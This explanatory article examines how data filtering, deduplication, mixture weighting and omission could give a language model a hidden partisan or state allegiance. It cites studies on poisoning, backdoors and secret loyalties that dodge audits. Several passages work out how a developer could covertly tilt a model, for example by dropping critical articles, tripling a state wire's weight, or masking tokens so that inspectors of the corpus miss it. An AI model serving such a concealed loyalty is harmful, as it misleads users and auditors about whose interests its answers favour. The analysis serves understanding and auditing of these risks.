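# How data selection, omission and mixture weighting can give an AI model a partisan or state allegiance

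## What does a developer choose when it assembles training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It learns to do this from a corpus, the text its developer trains it on. The corpora of current models run to trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could commission, so developers gather existing text, most of it from the web. They then discard most of what they gather and decide how often to train the model on the rest. These decisions can tilt a model towards a party, a leader or a state even when every document in the corpus is authentic.

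Developers give mostly technical reasons for how they choose training data. They want a model that is good at mathematics and code, cheap to train and unlikely to reproduce pornography. But they have many controls over the data, and the same controls can serve other purposes, including political ones.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large and general collection of text. It gets most of its knowledge of the world at this stage, including who governs where and what people say about them. Mid-training continues this process on a smaller, more heavily selected collection. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, using sample conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

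The fullest public record of this process covers Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on about 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and a short extension on long documents before post-training. Each stage uses different text because it serves a different purpose. Pretraining needs a large volume of text, so the team set aside for later any sources too small to matter among trillions of tokens. It also held back question-and-answer material until mid-training, because such text has an outsized effect on test scores and would have made other sources harder to compare.

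### One article on its way into the corpus

Suppose a newspaper publishes a report on a corruption inquiry into a government minister. Before a model can learn from the report, someone has to fetch it, often Common Crawl, a foundation that has copied billions of web pages a month into a free archive since 2008. A developer's candidate pool is everything it collects this way or could have used.

News sites can refuse to be crawled, usually through robots.txt, a public file listing the crawlers a site does not want. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites*, reported that 79 per cent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data. Among the 50 biggest, the BBC, *The New York Times* and the Associated Press blocked every AI bot in the analysis, while Fox News, GB News, *The Independent* and Politico blocked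 none. Only nine of the 50 allowed Common Crawl. The conservative *New York Post* and *Telegraph* also blocked every bot, so the split does not follow party lines. Still, a developer that obeys these files may end up with plenty of Fox News and nothing from the BBC's own site, even if nobody on its staff intended that.

Site owners' refusals to be scraped are fairly well documented. Anyone can read a robots.txt file, and Common Crawl publishes a registry of site owners who have opted out, as Tobitt (2026) noted in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. The same article reports that an American publishers' association has demanded that Common Crawl also delete what it has already copied, which would make old candidate pools harder to reconstruct. Refusing is also becoming easier. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) describes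 a proposed single instruction that would replace separate commands for each bot. AI companies can still ignore robots.txt or buy the text from a third party that scraped it.

A developer can instead pay for a licence. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. In such deals, the publisher and developer decide together what the developer may use, and outsiders seldom see the contract.

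Once the article is in the pool, rules and classifiers determine whether it stays. The crudest filter is a blocklist of web addresses, which Ettinger and colleagues used against spam and adult sites. Whoever maintains the list can remove everything on a newspaper's website by adding one line. Some developers also filter by content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a separate model trained to detect "policy-prohibited data". The developer writes the policy that defines what is prohibited, and that policy could include a political criterion as easily as a safety one.

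The developer then applies simple checks on length, symbols and repetition, and a language filter. FineWeb, a widely used English collection, includes only documents that a classifier scored at least 0.65 for English, and *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40 per cent of Common Crawl documents pass. If the minister governs in Hungary, this filter removes the Hungarian report and leaves foreign coverage in English. The Olmo team also kept only English. Its blocklist, simple checks and language filter together reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

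The team then removed duplicates, which cut about three-quarters of what was left. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, the team kept the document with the latest crawl date. A wire story on 300 sites therefore shrinks to one document, or to a few if editors reworded it. If a government has the same text printed in many outlets, removing duplicates reduces the government's share of the corpus, while a developer that skips this step leaves that share intact.

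A developer has to define quality before it can filter for it, even though the quality filter sounds like the most neutral step. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish examples of good text from a sample of ordinary web text. The good examples came from chatbot conversations, instruction-and-answer sets and forum posts that explain things simply, so a page scores high if it resembles a helpful explanation. That definition isn't political, but a ministry's calm explainer might well score higher than an angry editorial about the same minister. The Olmo team disclosed both the examples and the classifier, which together record this choice.

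Developers also inherit other teams' judgements about what to include. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run designed for complete auditing, yet its developers used four public collections that other teams had already filtered. They also kept the overlap between the two web collections.

### How often, and when

A document that survives the filters still has no fixed influence. That depends on its mixture weight, the share of training text that the developer draws from a given source, whatever the source's natural size. If a source holds *n* tokens, the run uses *T* tokens in all and the source has weight *w*, the model meets each of its tokens *wT/n* times on average. The counts that Ettinger and colleagues published give these figures for Olmo 3:

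| Source | Share of filtered pool | Share of training mix | Average uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Averages hide large differences in how often individual pages are used. The team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, one of them "Politics", divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality, and set how often to repeat the pages in each tier. In the example it gives, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are left out and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. The model could therefore be trained seven times on one report about a minister and never on another report about the same minister.

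The institute's team trained many very small models, each on a different blend of sources or topics, and measured them on a set of test tasks. It then fitted a formula that predicts scores from the blend and searched for the blend with the best predicted average, so nobody directly picked a percentage for politics. Science, mathematics and software received much more weight. When the researchers used test suites that stressed mathematics, code or question answering, the best blend changed accordingly, so whoever picks the tests indirectly picks the weights. The developers of OPEN-1B instead weighted each source in proportion to its size, so that the run went through every source at the same rate. Proportional weighting is also a choice, since it preserves whatever imbalance the pool already had.

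Finally, a developer chooses the order of the text, and many save what they prize most for the end. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a second phase of pretraining in which science, engineering, mathematics and code make up 70 per cent of the mix. Late text can have a large effect for its volume. In one Olmo trial, 10 billion tokens of further training, half of them mathematical, raised the score on a test of school mathematics problems by 38.2 points, though the added training was less than 0.2 per cent of the length of the pretraining run. A political lean may not respond as a narrow skill does, but anyone who wanted to influence a model with little text would look here first. The newspaper report reaches Olmo's mid-training only if it belongs to the high-quality selection of web pages that supplied 22.5 per cent of that stage.

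### What outsiders can see

An outsider can check nearly all of these choices for Olmo 3, because the institute released the cleaned pool, the final mixes and the code, and the raw crawl is public. Commercial developers disclose far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The indicators changed between the two editions, so part of the fall may reflect a different test, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they once released.

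European law now requires some disclosure of training data. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider has to describe the data from all stages of training and list the top 10 per cent of web domains by volume of text scraped. Smaller firms may list fewer. Providers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources", so a compliant summary can omit the mixture weights. The list covers only domains whose content the provider used, so it would omit a newspaper that the provider scraped and then excluded. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, about seven months before enforcement was due to start, and none came from the major providers.

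### Slant, allegiance and secret loyalty

A slant is a consistent lean, in a corpus or a model, towards one side of a contested matter, such as support for lower taxes. A principal is the person, party, company or state whose interests a developer or an attacker makes a model favour. An allegiance is a disposition to favour one principal over comparable others, as when a model excuses one party's scandals but condemns the same conduct in its rivals. Real cases of slant and allegiance are rarely this easy to tell apart.

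A secret loyalty is an allegiance that somebody intentionally put into a model without disclosing it to the model's users, operators or auditors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of whom such a model might serve. It distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as a directive in a company's published specification for its model, which regulators, customers and the press can at least argue about.

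Bias in a model is a worry because so many people now rely on a few models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a figure that 64 per cent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and they imagine policy briefings and intelligence assessments that consistently favour an adversary. Newspaper readers usually know whose paper they are reading, but someone who asks a model to summarise a dispute has no similar way to tell whose side it might favour. A bias too slight to notice in one answer could still matter across millions of answers.

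### Adding text and selecting text

Most research on hostile training data concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents that carry the message or the hidden instruction. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, hardly grew with the size of the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne put that number at only 250. An outsider can plant the documents by posting text where crawlers will find it, but they are then in the corpus, where an inspector can look for them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained on harmless data mixed with poisoned examples, in shares from 12.5 per cent down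 to about 3 per cent, and tests dataset monitoring at the same shares.

Selection can bias a model without any planted text. If a pool contains 1,000 genuine articles about a minister, 600 critical and 400 favourable, a developer can drop half of the critical ones and show the model each favourable one twice. The model then trains on 300 critical articles and 800 favourable ones, counting repeats. Criticism falls from 60 to 27 per cent of the coverage, though every article remains exactly as its newspaper printed it. Selection requires control over the training pipeline or something upstream, such as a public dataset or a country's press. Because it works by changing proportions, a few hundred documents among billions would not be enough.

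Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. That is probably right for crude bias, but an evaluation of the finished model measures only how it answers. The same bias could come from the developer's intent, from a quality classifier trained on chatbot conversations, or from publishers who blocked crawlers. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what was in the data pool and what the developer did with it.

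## How do mixture weights change what a model says?

At each position in the training text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next token a little more probable. A source with a larger mixture weight supplies more of the text and so causes more of these adjustments. Researchers can therefore estimate how far a change in weights should shift what a model has learned about a politician.

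### From weights to a balance of opinion

The penalty for a poor prediction is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a corpus has *k* sources with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ that add up to 1, training tries to minimise a weighted sum, as *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) sets out:

*w*₁ × (average loss on source 1) + *w*₂ × (average loss on source 2) + … + *w*ₖ × (average loss on source *k*)

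The weighted average of a model's losses on each source equals its average loss on one blended body of text in which each source appears in proportion to its weight. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the training distribution as a weighted average of the sources' distributions.

An ideal learner, with unlimited capacity and training time, would reproduce the proportions in the blended text. Suppose a certain phrase is followed by something favourable to a leader in 40 per cent of its occurrences in that text, and by something critical in the other 60 per cent. A model that gives the favourable continuation a probability *q* has an average loss of −0.4 log *q* − 0.6 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.4, regardless of which side is right.

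What matters for any one subject is the blend of text about that subject. Let *t* be the share of a source's text that deals with the leader, and *f* the share of that coverage which is favourable. The source then contributes *w* × *t* to the model's reading about the leader, of which *w* × *t* × *f* is favourable. Adding up over all the sources gives:

favourable share = (sum of *w* × *t* × *f*) ÷ (sum of *w* × *t*)

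A source with a tiny overall weight can dominate one subject, because most of a corpus is about other things. Suppose a state news agency makes up 0.1 per cent of the training text and devotes a fifth of its output to the country's leader, and 90 per cent of that coverage is favourable. In the rest of the text, one word in 20,000 concerns the leader, and 30 per cent of that coverage is favourable. The agency then supplies four-fifths of the training text about the leader, and raises the favourable share from 30 per cent to 78 per cent. A table of mixture weights would show only that the agency makes up 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

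The formula also implies that some kinds of weighting don't change the political balance. If a developer doubles the weight of all political text, the top and bottom of the fraction both double, so the model trains on more political text with the same balance. The balance shifts only when the developer gives different weights to outlets or articles that disagree with each other.

### Forty per cent to fifty-one

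For example, a developer might have 100 documents of equal length about a leader, 20 from a state wire service and 80 from independent papers. If 16 of the wire stories and 24 of the independent ones are favourable, the favourable share is 40 per cent. If the developer then shows the model each wire story three times, favourable documents become a narrow majority without any new text. The count is now 48 + 24 = 72 favourable documents out of 60 + 80 = 140, or 51.4 per cent.

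| Times the model sees each wire story | Favourable documents | All documents | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 80 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 56 | 120 | 46.7% |
| 3 | 72 | 140 | 51.4% |
| 7 | 136 | 220 | 61.8% |

The first row shows omission, which is a weight of zero. Repeating the wire's stories cannot raise the figure above 80 per cent, the share of those stories that are favourable, unless the developer also chooses among them. Only relative weight matters, so showing the model a random half of the independent articles has the same expected effect as showing it the wire's stories twice.

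A developer with no political aim could produce a similar shift. One standard rule that Chen and colleagues describe, uniform sampling, gives every source the same weight whatever its size. If the wire and the independent papers were two sources containing only these 100 documents, uniform sampling would raise the favourable share to 55 per cent. Another rule, temperature sampling, raises each source's natural share to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours small sources when *T* is above 1. The multilingual models XLM-R and mT5 used a *T* of 3.33 to balance languages. At that setting, a language with 1 per cent of the pool, alongside one with 99 per cent, would get about 20 per cent of the training text. The same setting would bring the favourable share in the worked example to almost exactly 50 per cent. Both rules can seem neutral because they balance sources,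 but they take no account of the opinions those sources express.

### Weighting is routine

Unequal weighting is old and unremarkable. OpenAI published the mixture for GPT-3 in 2020, for a training run of 300 billion tokens:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of pool | Share of training mix | Average uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
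| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it gave more weight to the sources it considered better. One of these was WebText2, which consisted of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least a few upvotes. It was sampled at several times its natural share of the data, which amplified the preferences of Reddit users. Different users would have upvoted different news sites, so this weighting could affect a model's political leanings even if the developer had no political motive.

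DeepMind chose the share of news more directly for its model Gopher. It fixed the shares of Wikipedia and code, then compared seven ways of dividing the rest. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), it settled on a division with 10 per cent news, which did well on all four test sets and best on a collection of news summaries. That is a lot of news, and by the formula above, the choice of newspapers would considerably influence how the model portrays politics.

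Practice has changed since GPT-3, which was trained on more than three passes through Wikipedia. Olmo 3 was trained on less than one, and its developers gave the extra weight to code and mathematics. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examined how far developers can trust the scores of small proxy models to predict the best mixture. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixtures in nearly the same order as models with a billion parameters did, while proxies with 1 million were unreliable. The number of proxies needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. In a trial with 64 sources and topics, the method improved average results by about 12 per cent over natural proportions, and the best mixture matched the performance of natural proportions in a third of the training steps.

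Given such gains, developers are unlikely to return to natural proportions. But the tests that guided the search covered mathematics, code and commonsense questions. Two mixtures could get identical scores even if one gave a leader's press office three times as much weight as the other did, and the search would have no basis for choosing between them. Olmix also reuses old results to save computation. When a source changes, it freezes the relative weights of the unaffected sources and recalculates only the rest. A political tilt in the early weights could therefore persist through several revisions without anyone reconsidering it.

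The same methods can also be used for goals other than raising test scores. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) presents a way to weight data sources so that training moves a base model closer to a chosen target model, as measured by the probabilities the two models assign to text. The paper does not propose a political use, but a developer who already had a small model with the desired allegiance could in principle use it as the target when calculating the weights.

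### Where real models depart from the formula

The favourable share is an average over all the contexts in which the subject comes up. A prompt can contain clues to the kind of text it belongs to, and a model's predictions depend on those clues. In the worked example, a sentence in the wire's official style should lead to something favourable about 80 per cent of the time, and one in the style of the independent papers about 30 per cent. Tripling the wire's weight need not change either figure much. It does change how the model continues a prompt without such clues, because the model then has to rely on the overall blend. Plain questions from ordinary users often lack these clues. Post-training also gives the model an assistant's voice, and the formula cannot predict which of the voices in the corpus that assistant will most resemble.

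An outlet's name can affect which articles a model picks, apart from what the articles say. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model chose from three articles on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. The model tended to pick the left-leaning or centrist article. When the researchers swapped the source labels, the model still selected stories with a right-leaning perspective if they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. So a source's weight in the training mixture could affect how much credit a model gives that outlet when reading articles, as well as what the model recalls from it. The experiment does not show whether mixture weights produced these preferences.

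Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested more cleanly whether models reproduce proportions by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both right and wrong answers. When the wrong answers all followed one consistent rule and were as frequent as the right ones, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters put 49 to 51 per cent of the probability on the right answer. In smaller models, when these wrong answers made up 60 per cent of the corpus, the wrong answer came out ahead in 72 per cent of comparisons, and at 80 per cent it came out ahead in 90 per cent. When the errors were random and as frequent as the right answers, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the right answer by 59 to 41. The inconsistency of the errors, rather than their falsehood, protected the right answer.

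Mathematical problems are very different from politics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. But the result fits the formula for text that follows a consistent line, which a disciplined state press produces. The paper also explains that if one answer always takes the same form and the alternatives take many, the single form can be the most probable answer even when its probability is below half. The same can happen with political coverage. Suppose the 16 favourable wire stories all repeat one sentence of praise, while the 60 critical documents make ten different complaints, with six documents for each. The praise is then the most common statement about the leader, even though only 40 per cent of the coverage is favourable.

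This matters because assistants often give one answer even when the corpus contains a range of views. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which a model answered 20 opinion-survey questions, each under five personas, with every combination repeated 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. If an assistant reports only the leading view, raising the favourable view's share from 40 to 51.4 per cent could turn a reliably critical answer into a reliably favourable one, while raising it from 10 to 21 per cent could leave the answer unchanged. However, the experiment did not trace the model's answers back to the training data, and post-training may determine many of them regardless of which view had the majority in pretraining.

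A real model also differs from the ideal learner in having limited capacity. It has to give up some patterns to store others, which can keep it from learning material that has a low weight. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied their weight. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 per cent of the training text or less, but about 80 per cent of them at a weight of 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped. At a weight of 20 per cent, recall was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 200 times. Their explanation is that a model of limited size reduces its loss more by learning common patterns of the web than by storing rare facts, until the facts become frequent enough to be worth storing.

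On this evidence, a small source could have no effect at all, contrary to the example of the agency with 0.1 per cent. But the threshold falls as models grow, and those 410-million-parameter models were trained on 1.28 million invented people with five facts each. Gu and colleagues also found that when they dropped some of the biographies at random, the model learned more of them in total, because each remaining one appeared more often. A press that keeps repeating a few things about one leader is much closer to this smaller set of biographies. The threshold also makes small proxy models poor guides to what a large model will absorb from a minor source, so a developer who checks for a slant with a small trial run may miss it.

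### What repeated text is worth

The worked example treats a third reading of a text as equal to the first. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested how close this is to true by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. With the same amount of training, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Repeating the data more than four times helped less, and the benefit fell quickly after about 16 readings.

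The formula fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues counts the first reading of a text plus *R* repeats as 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15)) readings of fresh text. Three readings then count as 2.87, and seven as 5.9. For the wire service, this discount would lower the favourable share after three readings only slightly, from 51.4 per cent to 50.9. Endless repetition would count as only 16 fresh readings, so the ceiling would fall from 80 per cent to 70. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers measured how well models predicted unseen text, not which opinions the models expressed. Repetition may teach a slogan more effectively than it teaches language in general.

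Repeating data a few times is now normal practice, so a multiplier of three on one group of sources would not look odd in a training recipe. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models trained on four passes through 570 billion tokens of selected web text, and the Olmo team limited repetition of any source to roughly four to seven times. In fine-tuning on long worked solutions, a form of post-training, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that more passes over a smaller set could beat one pass over a larger set.

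### Does late text count for more?

The formula also doesn't account for the order in which the model sees the text. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of training, which should reduce the effect of late text, but there is also less training left to undo that effect. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* that mid-training counters the diminishing returns of noisy text and makes learning more stable.

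Mixture weights can change a great deal in mid-training. Web pages fell from 76 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix to about 27 per cent of its mid-training mix, while mathematics and code together rose to nearly 40 per cent. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified about 6 per cent of sampled documents from Olmo's pretraining mix as left- or right-leaning, and 5 per cent from its mid-training mix, leaving out code and mathematics. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a late stage in which the developers dropped their lower-grade web text altogether and raised the weight of German again to serve an openly declared national aim.

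The evidence that data has a special effect late in training comes mainly from mathematics. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 35 to 83 per cent over a final stage of 100 billion tokens, although the format of the test also changed. That stage was almost a third of all the training and included a large set of mathematical instructions, so the gain is weak evidence about timing itself. The Olmo team's trials suggest that late training changes knowledge less than skill. Mathematical text produced a 38-point gain in those trials, but when half of a trial of the same size consisted of general questions and answers rewritten from Reddit, scores on non-scientific multiple-choice questions were only about 2 points higher than after a trial on web text alone. A lean towards a leader is probably more like general knowledge than arithmetic.

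Two recent papers give reasons to doubt that the last text a model trains on always has the most influence, though neither concerns opinions. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that training on abstract, non-linguistic data improved later question answering when it came before ordinary text, helped less in the middle and brought no average improvement at the end. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes a "primacy bias", in which early training on one kind of data changes how well a model can fit another kind afterwards, though the effect is weaker in larger models.

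At least one paper has tested this with political text, on models that are now very old. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) took the already pretrained RoBERTa and GPT-2 and trained them further on six partisan collections of news and social media. Left-leaning text generally moved the models' answers on a political questionnaire to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. Most of the shifts were small. On economic questions, they came to 0.90 points for news and 0.61 for social media, on a scale from −10 to 10. Most of the models' earlier lean survived, even though this last stage of training used only partisan text.

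## What happens when one side, or a whole subject, is left out?

Leaving a document out amounts to giving it a mixture weight of zero, but this can have a different kind of effect from a low weight. A model trained on even a little criticism of a leader can still repeat it, while a model trained on none may be unable to. What the model can still work out depends on whether the missing material is a source, such as one newspaper; a viewpoint, such as criticism of the leader in any newspaper; a whole subject, such as a corruption inquiry; or the links between facts, such as the articles that connect the inquiry with the sacking of the prosecutor.

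### Leaving out a source or a viewpoint

Of the 100 documents about a leader in the worked example, 56 are critical articles from independent papers. If the developer drops half of these, the model trains on 72 documents, and the favourable share rises from 40 per cent to 55.6 per cent. To reach that share by repetition alone, the developer would have to show the model each wire story a little more than four times. If the developer does both, dropping half of the critical articles and showing each wire story three times, 72 of 112 documents are favourable, or 64.3 per cent.

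| What the developer does | Favourable documents | All documents | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 40 | 100 | 40.0% |
| Drops half of the papers' criticism | 40 | 72 | 55.6% |
| Drops half of it and triples the wire | 72 | 112 | 64.3% |
| Drops the independent papers entirely | 16 | 20 | 80.0% |
| Drops all of the papers' criticism | 40 | 44 | 90.9% |

Dropping the independent papers entirely is easy, but it also removes the 24 favourable articles they ran, along with their football reports and recipes. Dropping only their critical articles takes more work, because a person or a classifier has to judge each one, but it raises the favourable share more.

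Removing half of the independent papers' criticism also changes the balance within their own coverage, which repetition does not. The favourable share of that coverage rises from 30 per cent to 46 (24 of 52). The model should then write more favourably about the leader even when a prompt imitates an independent paper, and it would wrongly represent the independent press as almost evenly divided about him.

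A model can often recover part of what a missing source reported, because other outlets quote it, summarise it or argue with it. If a news agency dismisses "baseless allegations" about a minister's villa, the model can still learn that the villa exists and that someone made allegations about it. A missing viewpoint also appears in other sources, but mostly in its opponents' words. If a leader's critics were left out, the model could probably still report that they exist, but it would have little to draw on if a user asked for their best argument.

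### Leaving out a whole subject

If the corpus contains nothing about the inquiry, the favourable share of coverage is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The best evidence on how a model then behaves comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, removing 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the mid-training documents. A weaker version passed the flagged mid-training documents to a classifier, which restored about half of them.

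The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test and showed no measurable loss of general ability. The effect of filtering still held after the team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about what they had missed, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers also tried mixing in papers that a language model had rewritten to contain errors. This gave no convincing gain over filtering alone, and the models' scores on the hazardous material often went up. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers were too inconsistent with one another to teach a coherent false belief.

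Filtering did not stop the models from using information they had not learned in training when it was in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well if the abstract came with the question.

A model that never trained on a corruption inquiry should likewise be able to summarise an article about it if a user pastes one in or a search tool fetches one. The gap would matter most to users who have never heard of the inquiry and so would not ask about it. If political facts are as hard to add back as biological ones, a company that builds on the model would need many more than a few hundred articles to fill the gap.

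A developer can also exclude individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods for removing medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, dropping documents worsened the prediction of medical text about as much as a 30-fold cut in training computation would have, while excluding tokens worsened it as much as a 7,000-fold cut. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

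In another version of the experiment, the medical tokens stayed in the text and the model read them as context, but it was not trained to predict them. A developer could treat sentences about an inquiry the same way. The corpus would still contain every newspaper article in full, but the model would have learned much less from those sentences than from the others. An inspector would need to see the training code as well as the text.

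Rathi and Radford's models, trained on data with medical text filtered out, still answered medical questions. Some produced nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and others gave fluent answers that were entirely false. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity. It could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model with a missing subject may therefore carry a usable signal that a question lies outside what it learned, but very little information about the subject itself.

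That signal is useful to a developer who wants the model to avoid a subject. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. A censor who wanted a model to decline questions about one inquiry but answer everything else normally would do better to remove sentences than whole articles.

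### Leaving out the links between facts

Suppose the corpus keeps one report that a prosecutor opened an inquiry into the leader's brother, another that she lost her job a week later, and a third that her successor closed the case. The developer removes only the commentaries that connect these events. Every event is still in the corpus, and if the three reports are neutral in tone, a count of favourable and critical documents may barely change.

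Models can sometimes restore such links. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training documents. In one of its five tasks, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used that fact in later answers. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complex structures. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about whether models can combine facts from training into new knowledge. Current models often reason at length before they answer, so they should do better at this, provided the question leads them to recall the right facts.

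Inferring a political explanation from separate reports is harder than identifying a city from enough hints, because the reports can fit more than one explanation. The three reports about the prosecutor are also consistent with her having been bad at her job. The commentaries gave a less innocent explanation, perhaps with evidence for it. A careful model trained without them might well describe the events accurately but not connect them.

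Omission may also affect which sources a model relies on. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training text confirmed than from sources it contradicted. Suppose an independent newspaper accuses a minister of taking bribes and a court later convicts him. If the developer keeps the accusation in the training data but leaves out the verdict, the model loses evidence that the newspaper was right and may rely less on its other reports.

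### From missing facts to attitudes

An allegiance involves more than a gap in knowledge, so the biology results apply to it only in part. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filters can remove most of what teaches scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A propensity, such as a readiness to produce abuse, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text. This would explain why filtering worked for biology when earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had sometimes left models easier to manipulate.

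Research on toxic text supports their caution. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. 4chan's share ranged from zero to 25 per cent. Without any intervention, the models became more toxic as that share rose. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity as they generated text, the least toxic were those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text.

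Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap. In a tiny test model, patterns that were rare in training overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples. In a model trained on little abusive text, the concept of abuse overlaps more with other concepts, so it is hard to suppress without disturbing them.

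If political criticism works in the same way, omitting it entirely could be a poor way to build a loyal model, because a model whose training data never included an accusation could accept it the first time a user makes it. A developer who wants a model to deflect attacks on a leader may do better to leave the attacks in the initial training data and later train the model to answer them.

The closest test of how omission affects a model's attitudes concerns AI itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined whether models misbehave more when their training text describes misbehaving AI systems. A model trained on text filtered with a blocklist to remove discussion of AI chose misaligned behaviour less often than one trained on everything. Keeping all the negative text and adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems, at 1 per cent of the size of the unfiltered corpus, reduced misaligned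 choices far more.

Leaving text out shifted a disposition, but favourable text shifted it more. The filter removed both good and bad coverage of AI, so it did not test the kind of omission in the leader example, where one side is dropped and the other kept. The biology experiments are a good guide to whether a model can name the prosecutor, but a much weaker guide to whether it will side with the leader.

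### Censored encyclopedias

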